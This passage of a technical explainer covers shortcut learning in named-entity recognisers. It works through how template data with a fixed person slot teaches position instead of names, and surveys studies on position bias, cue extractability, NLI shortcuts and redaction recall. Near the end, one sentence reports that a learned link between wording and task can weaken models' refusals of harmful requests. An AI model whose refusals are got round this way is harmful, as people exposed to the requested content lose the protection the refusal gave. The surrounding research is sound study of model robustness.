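Every person token updates the position weight w, but only one in N updates a particular name's weight, v. Since both weights start at zero, w = Nv throughout training. Weight decay, a common method for keeping weights small, preserves this ratio because it shrinks all weights by the same factor. In the template data, both features occur only on person tokens, so no example lowers w.

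The remaining tokens affect only the bias, b, and push it below zero. The running example has four person tokens to every 17 others. With that ratio and a small learning rate, b is about −5.5 by the time w reaches 10. If the list has 1,000 names, each name weight is then 0.01.

| Token | Score | Probability of PER |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria" in first place | 10 + 0.01 − 5.5 = 4.51 | 0.99 |
| "Maria" in second place | 0.01 − 5.5 = −5.49 | 0.004 |
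| "Yesterday" in first place | 10 − 5.5 = 4.50 | 0.99 |

In "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo", the classifier misses "Maria", a name that was in its training data, and wrongly marks "Yesterday", an adverb that was not. A name missing from the list would also score 0.99 if it were the first word.

The same arithmetic applies to the fixed words if the classifier also has a feature for the next word. In the template data, exactly one of "works", "lives", "flew" and "joined" follows each person, so the position weight equals the sum of the four verb weights, and a verb gets on average a quarter of the weight of position. If the features again add up to 10 for a person in first place, position contributes about 8, the verb 2 and the name almost nothing. With the bias still at −5.5, "Maria" before "flew" in second place gets a probability of 0.03, and "Yesterday" in first place gets 0.92. Position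 therefore has more weight than the fixed words too, though the difference is much smaller than it is for names.

The weights on the names stay smaller than the weight on position because the factor 1 − p shrinks during training. It is 0.5 at the start but about 0.01 once w has reached 10. By then the classifier makes almost no errors on the training data, so the weights on the names hardly change. This is an example of gradient starvation, in which one feature reduces the loss so much that the gradient becomes too small for the model to learn other predictive features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Pezeshki and colleagues formalised the effect in 2021.

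Shah and colleagues (2020) examined a related idea, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of deep networks to settle on a simple decision boundary that uses only a few features. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, tested the idea on discrete inputs, which are closer to words. The input had an easy cue, which took one of two values, and a reliable feature, which took one of up to 500 values, each with its own weight. The cue alone gave 96% accuracy in the hardest setting, while the reliable feature always gave the right answer.

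A linear classifier often stayed for a long time at the accuracy it could get from the cue alone. With 50 reliable values, it took 3,680 iterations to reach 100%, and with 500 values it took 11,127. When Chiang made the cue much less useful, it took only 306 and 576. In a two-layer version, the weights on the cue grew faster at first. Chiang suggests that learning slows as the number of values grows because each value occurs less often, which is also why a longer list of names weakens each name's weight.

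Chiang's cue was wrong on some training examples, and those errors eventually forced the classifier to learn the reliable feature. The templates, however, produce no such errors because their position cue is always right.

The factor of N depends on the optimiser. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and so enlarges the steps for rare features. If every batch contained every name equally often, Adam would give position and each name the same weight. Real batches contain only some of the names, so position would keep an advantage, but one much smaller than N. Chiang used Adam, and the model still learned the easy cue first.

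### How pretraining narrows the gap

The least realistic assumption in the classifier above is that all names are unrelated. In a pretrained encoder, "Maria" and "Ahmed" have similar vectors, which share a component that roughly indicates "looks like a person's name". Training updates the weight on that component at every person token, as often as it updates the weight for position, so the factor of N disappears.

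The strength of each signal in the encoder's vectors then becomes important. If a signal has size s, its weight grows in proportion to s, and the classifier multiplies that weight by s again to get the score. The signal's contribution is therefore proportional to s². A name signal twice as strong as the position signal contributes four times as much. The following table keeps the total contribution at 10 and the bias at −5.5, and ignores the tiny weights for individual names:

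| Name signal | "Maria" first | "Maria" second | "Yesterday" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate feature for each of 1,000 names | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Shared, half as strong as position | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Shared, as strong as position | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shared, twice as strong as position | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

All four classifiers perform equally well on the templates. On the new sentence, the first two tag both words incorrectly. The third, whose name and position signals are equally strong, misses "Maria" but correctly leaves "Yesterday" unmarked. The last tags both words correctly. Pretraining can therefore prevent the failure, but only if it makes the name signal strong enough relative to the position signal.

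Two things favour position over names. "Oslo" and "Lufthansa" are also names, so they share some of the features that make "Maria" look like a name. Training therefore has to distinguish people's names from other names, a step that "first in the sentence" doesn't require. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder itself, and may amplify whichever signal already reduces the loss.

Chiang theorises that pretraining helps because it teaches the encoder which words a context makes likely, so a classifier can rely on this information instead of the word itself. BERT learns this by predicting hidden words from the rest of the text. In small networks, this kind of pretraining cut the iterations needed to overcome the easy cue from 1,953 to 857 in the setting with 500 values.

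Chiang also tested the idea on CoNLL-2003 by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the test sentences with names from another dataset. A network without pretraining reached an F1 of 38.7 on these sentences, and one pretrained on the CoNLL-2003 training text reached 56.5. But the shortcut in this test was remembering the names. Chiang's argument does not cover the position cue, because pretraining hides words but leaves their positions visible, which BERT needs to predict the hidden words.

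### How easily a model can extract each feature

The size of a signal is one aspect of how easily a classifier can recover a feature from a model's vectors. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) call this ease of recovery extractability in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. To measure it, they train a classifier to detect the feature and calculate how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. If the classifier quickly becomes accurate, it takes few bits, and the feature is easy to extract.

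In their first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, and the researchers varied the rule that determined the correct answer. They also varied the share of counterexamples, which were training sequences that contained a 2 but did not satisfy the rule. When the rule was "contains the number 1", which is about as easy to detect as the cue, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate the errors. When the rule was "the first number equals the last", which was about 1,000 times harder to extract, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

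Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to judge whether generated English sentences were grammatical. Across 20 pairs of cue and rule, relative extractability correlated significantly with which feature the models used. The easier the correct feature was to extract, the less evidence against the cue the models needed to use it. Lovering and colleagues caution in a later note that they did not show that the relationship is causal.

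*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar result for another training method. Its measurements on GPT-2 also show that how easily the cue can be extracted, relative to the correct feature, depends greatly on which features are chosen. In one sentiment task the cue was about five times easier to extract than the correct feature, and in another it was more than five times harder.

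Image models behave similarly. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that when two image features predicted the label equally well, models mainly represented one of them, usually the one a linear classifier could decode best before training. Models sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was linear. So even if names predict the label perfectly, a model will use them only if they are at least as accessible as position.

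For a BERT recogniser, "first in the sentence" should be very easy to extract, because the same vector P[1] is added to every first word's embedding. "Is a person's name" may also be easy, because the pretrained vectors of names are similar. None of these experiments compares the two in a recogniser, so we would have to measure the outcome for a particular encoder and template set.

### Which of two cues language models learn

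The closest test of position against meaning used data made from templates. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks in which a surface feature and a linguistic feature predicted the label equally well. One of the five surface features was whether the sentence began with "the". The linguistic features included whether the main verb ended in "-ing" and whether the sentence contained an adjective. After fine-tuning, they tested the models on sentences from other templates, where the two features predicted different labels.

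They compared the public RoBERTa-base model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, with 12 versions they had pretrained on one million to one billion words. Separate tests showed that most of the models could detect both kinds of feature, but the 12 smaller-data models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

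The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences contradicted the surface one. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never switched completely. The four templates contain no counterexamples, as in the condition where most of these models relied on the surface feature.

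The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they strongly preferred capitalisation patterns and, to a lesser extent, particular words and word order. These were sentence-classification tasks, and detecting a person's name is probably easier than detecting a grammatical construction. A recogniser based on RoBERTa might therefore prefer the intended feature more often than these models did.

Pretraining on little text still leads to the same problem. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports results on Warstadt and colleagues' tasks for models that competing teams pretrained on small corpora. Most scores were negative, which indicates a preference for surface features. But one model, ELC-BERT, scored well above zero on average and sometimes outscored the much larger Llama 2. Changing a model's architecture can therefore change which feature it prefers, without more pretraining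 data.

Recent language models can also learn a cue that occupies a single token. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, inserted a date into the training texts of one class and fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional parameters. Of 25,000 test texts, a model trained without the dates assigned 14,003 to class 0. When every test text contained a date, a model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 texts to class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1.

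The position of the inserted token made little difference. In tests with film reviews and a 335-million-parameter encoder, Mateos Salles put a single token at the beginning, at the end or in a random place. At the lowest LoRA setting, accuracy was 4.1 to 4.2 percentage points higher on reviews with the token than on clean ones for all three placements. Mistral-Small, a larger model with 24 billion parameters, showed a difference of 12.3 points when dates equal to a tenth of the text's length appeared in half of the training reviews of one class. The cue in these tests was the presence of inserted tokens, and their position did not predict the label. The models learned this shortcut even though the reviews were full of words that express an opinion.

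## Predictions that follow the first word

When a recogniser relies on position, its errors follow a recognisable pattern. The table below is for a hypothetical model that tags the first word, and only the first word, as PER, but still identifies organisations and places by the words before them.

| Sentence | Correct entities | Model's entities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday it rained in Oslo. | Oslo (LOC) | Yesterday (PER), Oslo (LOC) | 0.5 | 1 |
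| Maria met Ahmed in Oslo. | Maria (PER), Ahmed (PER), Oslo (LOC) | Maria (PER), Oslo (LOC) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lufthansa flew to Oslo. | Lufthansa (ORG), Oslo (LOC) | Lufthansa (PER), Oslo (LOC) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Of works at Lufthansa. | Lufthansa (ORG) | Of (PER), Lufthansa (ORG) | 0.5 | 1 |

Marking an ordinary word as an entity lowers only precision, and missing a name lowers only recall. Labelling "Lufthansa" as a person lowers both, because the model has made a false prediction and missed a true organisation. If the developer scores each type separately, this error lowers precision for persons and recall for organisations.

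The nonsense sentence "Of works at Lufthansa" is useful only in comparison with "Maria works at Lufthansa". If the first word gets the same tag in both, the word itself has little effect on the tag. But the model may be using the verb instead of the position, since the fixed-word rule also tags whatever comes before "works". "Blorf" would be a worse test word than "Of", because the rest of the sentence suggests that Blorf is somebody with a job, so PER would be a sensible guess.

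Over a whole text, the damage depends on how often sentences open with a person. Suppose a share q of the sentences do, and each sentence contains m people's names on average. The first-word rule makes one prediction per sentence, so for persons

- precision = q
- recall = q / m

In the templates, every sentence opens with its only name (q = m = 1), so always labelling the first word as a name gives perfect precision and recall. In an email archive where one sentence in ten opens with a name and half of the sentences contain one name (q = 0.1, m = 0.5), the same rule has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.2.

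A model that relies only partly on position may show some of these errors and not others. With equally strong name and position signals, the simple classifier from the previous section missed "Maria" in second place but correctly left "Yesterday" unmarked. A developer would then see low recall with normal precision. This case is harder to notice because checking the marked words reveals no errors.

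### Question answering with every answer in the first sentence

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that trains a recogniser on templates with a fixed person slot and then measures these errors. The best evidence about cause comes from other tasks, in which researchers deliberately fixed the answer's position in the training data. Models trained on natural text provide the best evidence about NER itself, but position is a much weaker cue in that text.

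*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest controlled experiment. It used SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of words from an accompanying passage. The model scores every token twice, once as the start of the answer and once as the end. BERT does this by applying the same weights to each token's vector, much as a recogniser does when it assigns tags.

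Of the 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko and colleagues trained three models on only those questions, and trained the same models on a random sample of the same size. BiDAF is an older recurrent network, and XLNet is a transformer that encodes relative positions. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

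| Model | Random sample, all test questions | First-sentence training, all test questions | First-sentence training, answer in first sentence | First-sentence training, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 72.91 | 4.34 |
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 85.81 | 12.12 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 87.24 | 16.77 |

On questions like those in its training data, the biased BERT scored 85.81, within three points of a BERT trained on all of SQuAD. A developer who tested only on these questions would have found nothing wrong. The biased BERT nearly always failed on other questions, even though it had trained on more than 28,000 real questions about varied text. Relative position encoding helped XLNet only slightly.

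The first-sentence examples contained enough information to learn the task. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, so that answers could fall anywhere in the input, BERT's overall score rose from 37.48 to 81.18. Shuffling the sentences of each passage instead raised it to 81.90. They caution that a finer bias, such as one towards particular word positions, could bring the problem back. The templates have this bias, because each input is a single sentence and the name is always its first word.

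In the biased BERT, each word's final vector was more similar to its original embedding for the first few words of a passage than for later ones. The output scores also followed this similarity more closely than in an ordinary BERT, especially in the last few layers. The biased model's vectors therefore seem to contain less information about which word they represent after the first few words.

The effect was weaker when the answers were always in a later sentence. BERT scored 43.14 overall after training on second-sentence answers, 52.89 for the third sentence and 58.01 for the fourth, even though these training sets were smaller. Ko and colleagues attribute this to less distinct sentence boundaries, since the word position where the fourth sentence starts varies between passages. By that reasoning, a recogniser trained on entities that always come first should be especially vulnerable,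 because the position of the first word never varies.

The problem also appeared outside SQuAD. On questions about CNN articles, BERT scored 27.99 after training on 17,000 first-sentence answers and 56.15 after training on 17,000 answers from later sentences. On a dataset of Google search queries, however, training on first-sentence answers gave the higher score, 56.79 compared with 49.59 for later sentences.

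Later work on question answering also suggests that models rely on position. According to *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (2024), Shinoda and colleagues found in 2022 that models do worse when the answer is in a relative position that did not occur in training.

### Ko and colleagues' remedy

Ko and colleagues' most successful remedy gives the model the position cue for free during training. If pᵢ is the model's own probability that the answer starts at token i, and bᵢ is a score based only on position, training uses the combination

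p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g log bᵢ)

For the biased data, the position term log bᵢ is 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for every other word. Because this term already favours the first sentence, the model gains little from learning to favour it too. It can still reduce its errors by learning which words answer the question. At test time, the position term is removed and the prediction uses only pᵢ.

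BERT's score depended heavily on the strength g. With g fixed at 1, the position term multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by e, or about 2.7, and the overall score rose only from 37.48 to 42.24. When the model learned g for each example, g averaged 7.42, a factor of about 1,700, and the overall score reached 81.64, with 79.79 on answers outside the first sentence. By comparison, giving the words random but ordered position numbers during training raised the overall score to 50.49.

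The remedy lowers scores only slightly when the training data are not badly skewed. Trained on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.44 with the remedy and 88.63 without it. When XLNet was trained on the biased data, the remedy lowered its score by about five points on questions answered in the first sentence but raised it by about 61 on the rest.

It would probably work less well on the four templates. In SQuAD, a model that knows the answer is in the first sentence must still find the right words there, whereas in the templates the first token is always a person. A strong enough position term would therefore predict every PER tag by itself, leaving the model almost no errors from which to learn about names.

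### The same pattern in newer models

Models newer than BERT and XLNet behave similarly in document retrieval. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models, including ModernBERT and Qwen3-0.6B, to turn queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. A language model wrote queries, each answerable from only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article. Three other models checked each query, and Yu and colleagues kept only the queries on which all three agreed. Each retriever then trained on about 41,000 examples with the relevant passage always in the same third of the article.

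All eight models became biased towards the part of the document that had contained the relevant text in training. One test scored rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the right document nearer the top. When the relevant text came at the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When it came late, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. One of the eight has no position encoding, but it developed the same bias. Yu and colleagues note that it could still get position from the causal mask and the boundaries of the text.

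Shortcut learning is the suggested explanation, and results from a fourth version of the training data support it. When relevant text was spread evenly over the three parts, the gap between a model's best and worst positions on that test was 57% to 87% smaller than with its worst one-position version.

Models with the position bias sometimes scored higher on ordinary benchmarks. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and the evenly trained ones 0.357. A random split of template sentences has the same defect in a more extreme form, because the test entities appear in the same positions as the training entities.

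Retrieval was harmed less than question answering, perhaps because a document's other sentences share the query's topic and so help identify the document. A recogniser has less context to use, since the sentence around a name may contain few clues.

### How recognisers score when the same sentence comes later

The closest measurement on NER itself comes from Ben Amor and colleagues, who did not use templates. They fine-tuned models on CoNLL-2003, leaving out unusually short and long sentences. They then repeated each test sentence up to ten times in one input, with a separator between copies, and scored each copy by itself. The tenth copy has the same words in the same order as the first, but comes much later in the input. These are the F1 scores:

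| Model | Sentence on its own | Fifth copy | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.66 | 89.04 | 88.35 |
| BERT with relative positions | 90.47 | 85.77 | 85.53 |
| RoFormer (rotary positions) | 85.34 | 82.7 | 81.38 |
| ELECTRA | 91 | 84.9 | 83.91 |
| BLOOM | 75.15 | 70.87 | 68.8 |
| GPT-2 | 79.16 | 57.3 | 43.3 |

Every model did worse on later copies, however it encoded position. BERT and ELECTRA were almost equal on ordinary sentences, but by the tenth copy ELECTRA was more than four points behind. A normal test set would not have shown this difference, as we would expect if the training data do not determine how much a model should rely on position.

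GPT-2's score fell by almost 36 points, even though repeating the sentence should help it. GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, so when it processes "Maria" in a later copy, it can already use the whole sentence from the previous copy. The standard deviation between training runs was 11 points at the tenth copy, so the exact size of the drop means little.

On OntoNotes 5.0, the larger corpus, BERT fell from 83.89 to 81.76 and ELECTRA from 84.49 to 78.6. Most of the models without absolute position embeddings lost mainly recall there, while their precision stayed fairly stable. They missed entities in later positions, the second error in the table at the start of this section, more often than they predicted entities that weren't there.

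These figures mix the effects of position and length. The tenth copy comes late in the input, but that input is also at least ten times as long as the original sentence, and the models had trained only on single sentences. The repetition itself is also unusual. Ben Amor and colleagues acknowledge the link between position and length and leave a deeper analysis to future work.

On CoNLL-2003, randomly shifting BERT's position numbers during training, without making the inputs longer, reduced the loss at the tenth copy from 2.31 points to 1.27. Position itself therefore seems to account for part of the loss on that dataset, though the same change did not help on OntoNotes.

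They also report that BERT correctly tagged the real name "Bitar" as a person in a CoNLL-2003 sentence, but as an organisation when a different sentence came before it. This resembles the case of "Maria" after "Yesterday", except that the added sentence also changed the context.

BERT's losses are far smaller than the first-word rule would cause. BERT still finds most of the entities in the tenth copy, which starts roughly a hundred words into the input, while a model that followed the rule strictly would miss Maria after a single added word. The training data probably explain the difference, since CoNLL-2003 has many people's names well after the first word and the four templates have none. The natural-text results are therefore better evidence that position affects recognisers than of how badly a template-trained one would fail.

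### Errors that users report

Users of NER tools describe similar errors, but usually without enough detail to establish the cause. The user in *NER Model Features* who worried about a first-word bias was trying to prevent it and had not observed it.

Another thread, *NER model fails to detect if first word is an entity*, describes the opposite error. A user had trained a biomedical recogniser that missed "Endothelial cells" at the start of a sentence but correctly tagged the phrase as anatomy when the user typed a comma in front of it. The model found the drug and gene names later in the sentence with or without the comma.

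The training texts may rarely have started with an anatomical term, in which case the model could have learned that such terms do not start a sentence. Missing or misaligned labels at the start of the training texts could have the same effect. The comma both shifts "Endothelial" from first position and puts a token before it, so the two versions differ in more than position. Capital letters are an unlikely cause, since the user's configuration names an encoder that ignores case. The thread ends without an explanation, although another user reported a similar problem that went away after the data was cleaned.

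Position can also appear to matter at the end of a sentence. In *Train model for certain, repeating mislabelling*, a user's model tagged the German word "ein" ("a" or "one") as an organisation whenever it came last. The user suspected conflicting labels.

A small tutorial example shows how hard such cases are to interpret. In *How to Train spaCy NER Model*, Mattingly (2021) trained a recogniser on two sentences, "Treblinka is a small village in Poland" and "Wikipedia notes that Treblinka is not large". The model then found the name in "The village of Treblinka is located in Poland", but missed it near the end of a longer sentence that began "Mark, from New York". According to Mattingly, the model had learned the name only in contexts with words such as "village" and "Wikipedia".

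That is plausible, but the name's position explains the results just as well. Treblinka is the first word of one training sentence and the fourth of the other. It is also the fourth word of the test sentence where the model found it, but the twelfth of the one where the model failed. The next word fits the results too, because "is" follows the name in both training sentences and in the successful test, but not in the failed one. Two training sentences and two tests are too few to tell these explanations apart.

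High scores on generated data can also hide other kinds of errors. In *Training NER models with synthetic data sets*, a user generated template sentences to teach a model to tell dates of birth from other dates, such as dates of death, and reported about 94% accuracy. Someone replied that they were curious how the model would do on real text, but the thread contains no answer. A later reply pointed out a formatting mistake in the generator that had probably caused the training program to treat the wrong dates as correct.

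### What a redaction tool leaves visible

These errors matter most in redaction, where a program hides whatever the recogniser marks. If the program replaces each entity with its tag, the first-word rule turns "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo" into "[PER] Maria flew to [LOC]". The output looks redacted but still contains Maria's name. In the email archive described earlier, with a recall of 0.2, four out of five names would remain visible.

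Missing even a few names can be serious. If a tool finds 95% of names and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of hiding every name in a document that contains ten. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) describes a missed entity in this setting as a data protection failure with legal consequences. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter's misses may expose sensitive information, and that hiding too much can remove details a reviewer needs.

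Zafar and Nowaczyk tested three current tools on clean template sentences and on messier ones, with typos, abbreviations, mixed languages or missing punctuation. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell:

| Tool | Precision, clean to messy | Recall, clean to messy |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy's large English model | 0.678 to 0.676 | 0.853 to 0.706 |
| Presidio | 0.755 to 0.744 | 0.893 to 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.925 to 0.920 | 0.917 to 0.787 |

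Unfamiliar input therefore tends to leave more information exposed without producing many more false marks. SpaCy's recall fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for locations, but only from 0.967 to 0.951 for people's names. Zafar and Nowaczyk did not test the effect of word position, and the general-purpose tools they studied had not been trained on four fixed templates.

Privacy Filter does not seem to favour the first word either. In the tests on short inputs, its recall and precision for people's names were both lower when the name came first than when a phrase introduced it (precision was 0.793 compared with 0.912). A model that had learned the first-word rule should have done better with the name first.

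Training on synthetic text does not by itself cause the problem. The detector that Zaratiana and colleagues trained entirely on varied synthetic texts had the highest F1 of the models they compared on natural legal and medical documents. It marked too many words as names, and sometimes confused people with organisations, products or common nouns. A position rule would produce such errors on the first word of a sentence, but they can equally come from a model that has only partly learned what names look like.

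Some tools, including Privacy Filter, let users trade precision for recall. Whether this helps recover missed names depends on how strongly the model relies on position. In the previous section's classifier with equally strong signals, "Maria" in second place and "Yesterday" in first place both had a probability of 0.38, so any threshold low enough to hide the name would also hide the adverb. When the position signal was twice as strong, "Maria" had a probability of 0.03, and a threshold that low would hide much of the text.

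## Sentence patterns, neighbouring words and memorised names as other cues

Suppose the developer of the running example hears about the position cue and puts "Yesterday" in front of half of the 5,000 sentences. The first-word rule now fails on 2,500 of them, so training no longer favours it. But the model still doesn't have to learn what a person's name is, because at least three other rules fit every sentence:

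- **Subject rule:** the grammatical subject of the sentence is a person.
- **Fixed-word rule:** as before, the token in front of one of the four verbs is a person.
- **List rule:** a token that filled a person slot in the training data is a person.

The table shows new sentences on which these rules disagree. "Ngozi" is a name missing from the developer's list.

| New sentence | Subject rule | Fixed-word rule | List rule | Correct |
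|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday Ngozi flew to Oslo. | Ngozi | Ngozi | nobody | Ngozi |
| Yesterday Lufthansa flew to Oslo. | Lufthansa | Lufthansa | nobody | nobody |
| Yesterday Lufthansa hired Maria. | Lufthansa | nobody | Maria | Maria |
| Yesterday Ngozi hired Maria. | Ngozi | nobody | Maria | Ngozi, Maria |

The subject rule and the fixed-word rule give different predictions only when the verb is new, as with "hired". Similar rules apply to organisations and places. For example, a model that relied on "at" would tag "home" as an organisation in "Maria stayed at home".

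### Grammatical patterns

The best-known evidence that models learn shortcuts from sentence structure comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by people. They suspected that the models assumed a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The assumption is correct for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

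McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The templates cover this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of the templates. BERT and three older models were nearly always right where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

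MNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. About half of the contradicting pairs have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model can treat those pairs as exceptions and keep the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) still reports only 9.5% accuracy for ordinary BERT-base on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails.

Generated data can strengthen such a shortcut, depending on how closely the cue and the label are correlated. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then trained it further on sentence pairs written by another copy of the model. They expected its HANS scores to fall, but found no consistent decline. By their counts, 90% of the overlapping pairs in MNLI were implications, compared with 92% in the generated data, so the cue had hardly become more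 reliable.

They then selected generated pairs so that every implication had complete word overlap and no other pair did. With this training set, accuracy dropped towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. The four templates resemble this second dataset because their cues are always right.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used data even closer to templates, although their task was completing facts. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of Wikipedia facts, covering 17 relations such as country, occupation and genre. They treated each relation as a subject area and gave it one sequence of parts of speech that no other relation used. Country sentences, for example, had a verb, an adverb and a participle after the subject. Every sentence described the two things only as associated, so no word named the relation.

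This produced 21,606 training examples with 10,225 different subjects. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, then had them complete five versions of each sentence. The scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The last column gives its accuracy when the pair appeared in a sentence from another area, such as Paris and France in the sentence for genre.

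| Version | Country sentence, to be completed with "France" | Own area | Another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
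| Paraphrase | (the same meaning with a different grammatical pattern) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The effect persisted in larger models. With exact sentences, using another area's template lowered accuracy by 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.54 for the largest. The accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning fell from 0.94 to 0.37. On paraphrases in their own area, however, accuracy rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.75 and then 0.84.

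Shaib and colleagues conclude that grammar can override meaning, since the model answered "France" just as often after the antonym sentence. But the model must also have used some of the words, because it scored 0.13 on the disfluent sentence and about 0.94 on the exact one, although both have the same sequence of parts of speech.

The antonym sentence keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". These small fixed words may therefore explain part of the high antonym score. The antonym sentence also doesn't fully reverse the meaning, because lacking a detachment is close to having a connection.

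The wrong answers help explain the drop with another area's template. When OLMo-2-7B was given Catalonia in the sentence for "instance of", it answered "province" instead of "Spain". That is a reasonable answer for the relation it had learned with that sentence, and nothing else in the sentence indicated that the test called for a country. The experiment is strong evidence that models learn to associate a repeated wording with a kind of answer, but weaker evidence that they would misread a clearly worded question.

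Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection that turns older datasets into instructions with fixed templates. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered its exact wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then rewrote the instructions with synonyms. On a task about the sentiment of social-media posts, accuracy differed widely between the two groups:

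| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Part of this difference follows from how Shaib and colleagues chose the groups. A template that worked with its original wording will probably work with synonyms too, whether or not the model associates grammar with subject areas. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, so the researchers call their results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. On an NLI task, Llama-4-Maverick scored almost the same in both groups (0.84 and 0.81), which they attribute to memorised examples. They report that the association between wording and task can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models.

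A recogniser trained on the four templates would probably learn the verbs before it learned the general idea of a subject. Every subject in those templates comes directly before one of four verbs, and the disfluent scores indicate that models use particular words as well as the pattern.

### Fixed words next to the name

Even the strongest models can answer from a few small words when a dataset allows it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from NLI examples, which should make many of them impossible to answer. They tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept. For example, if guessing gives 33% accuracy, a model that falls from 90% to 60% has kept 47% of its above-chance accuracy.

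On MNLI, the systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, they kept only 14% to 29%. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

To rule out the possibility that the models had remembered MNLI from pretraining, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples around Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. When the researchers instead removed function words, such as "not" and "the", that advantage reversed. The models had therefore been relying on function words that happened to go with certain answers.

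Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Reasoning may reduce reliance on such cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 examples per task. Even so, the small encoders that developers train as recognisers do not reason before tagging a word.

A single word can act as a cue. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) describes NLI models that had probably learned to associate "again" in a related context with the label "neutral". They then gave this label to new examples that resembled the old ones but had a different correct answer.

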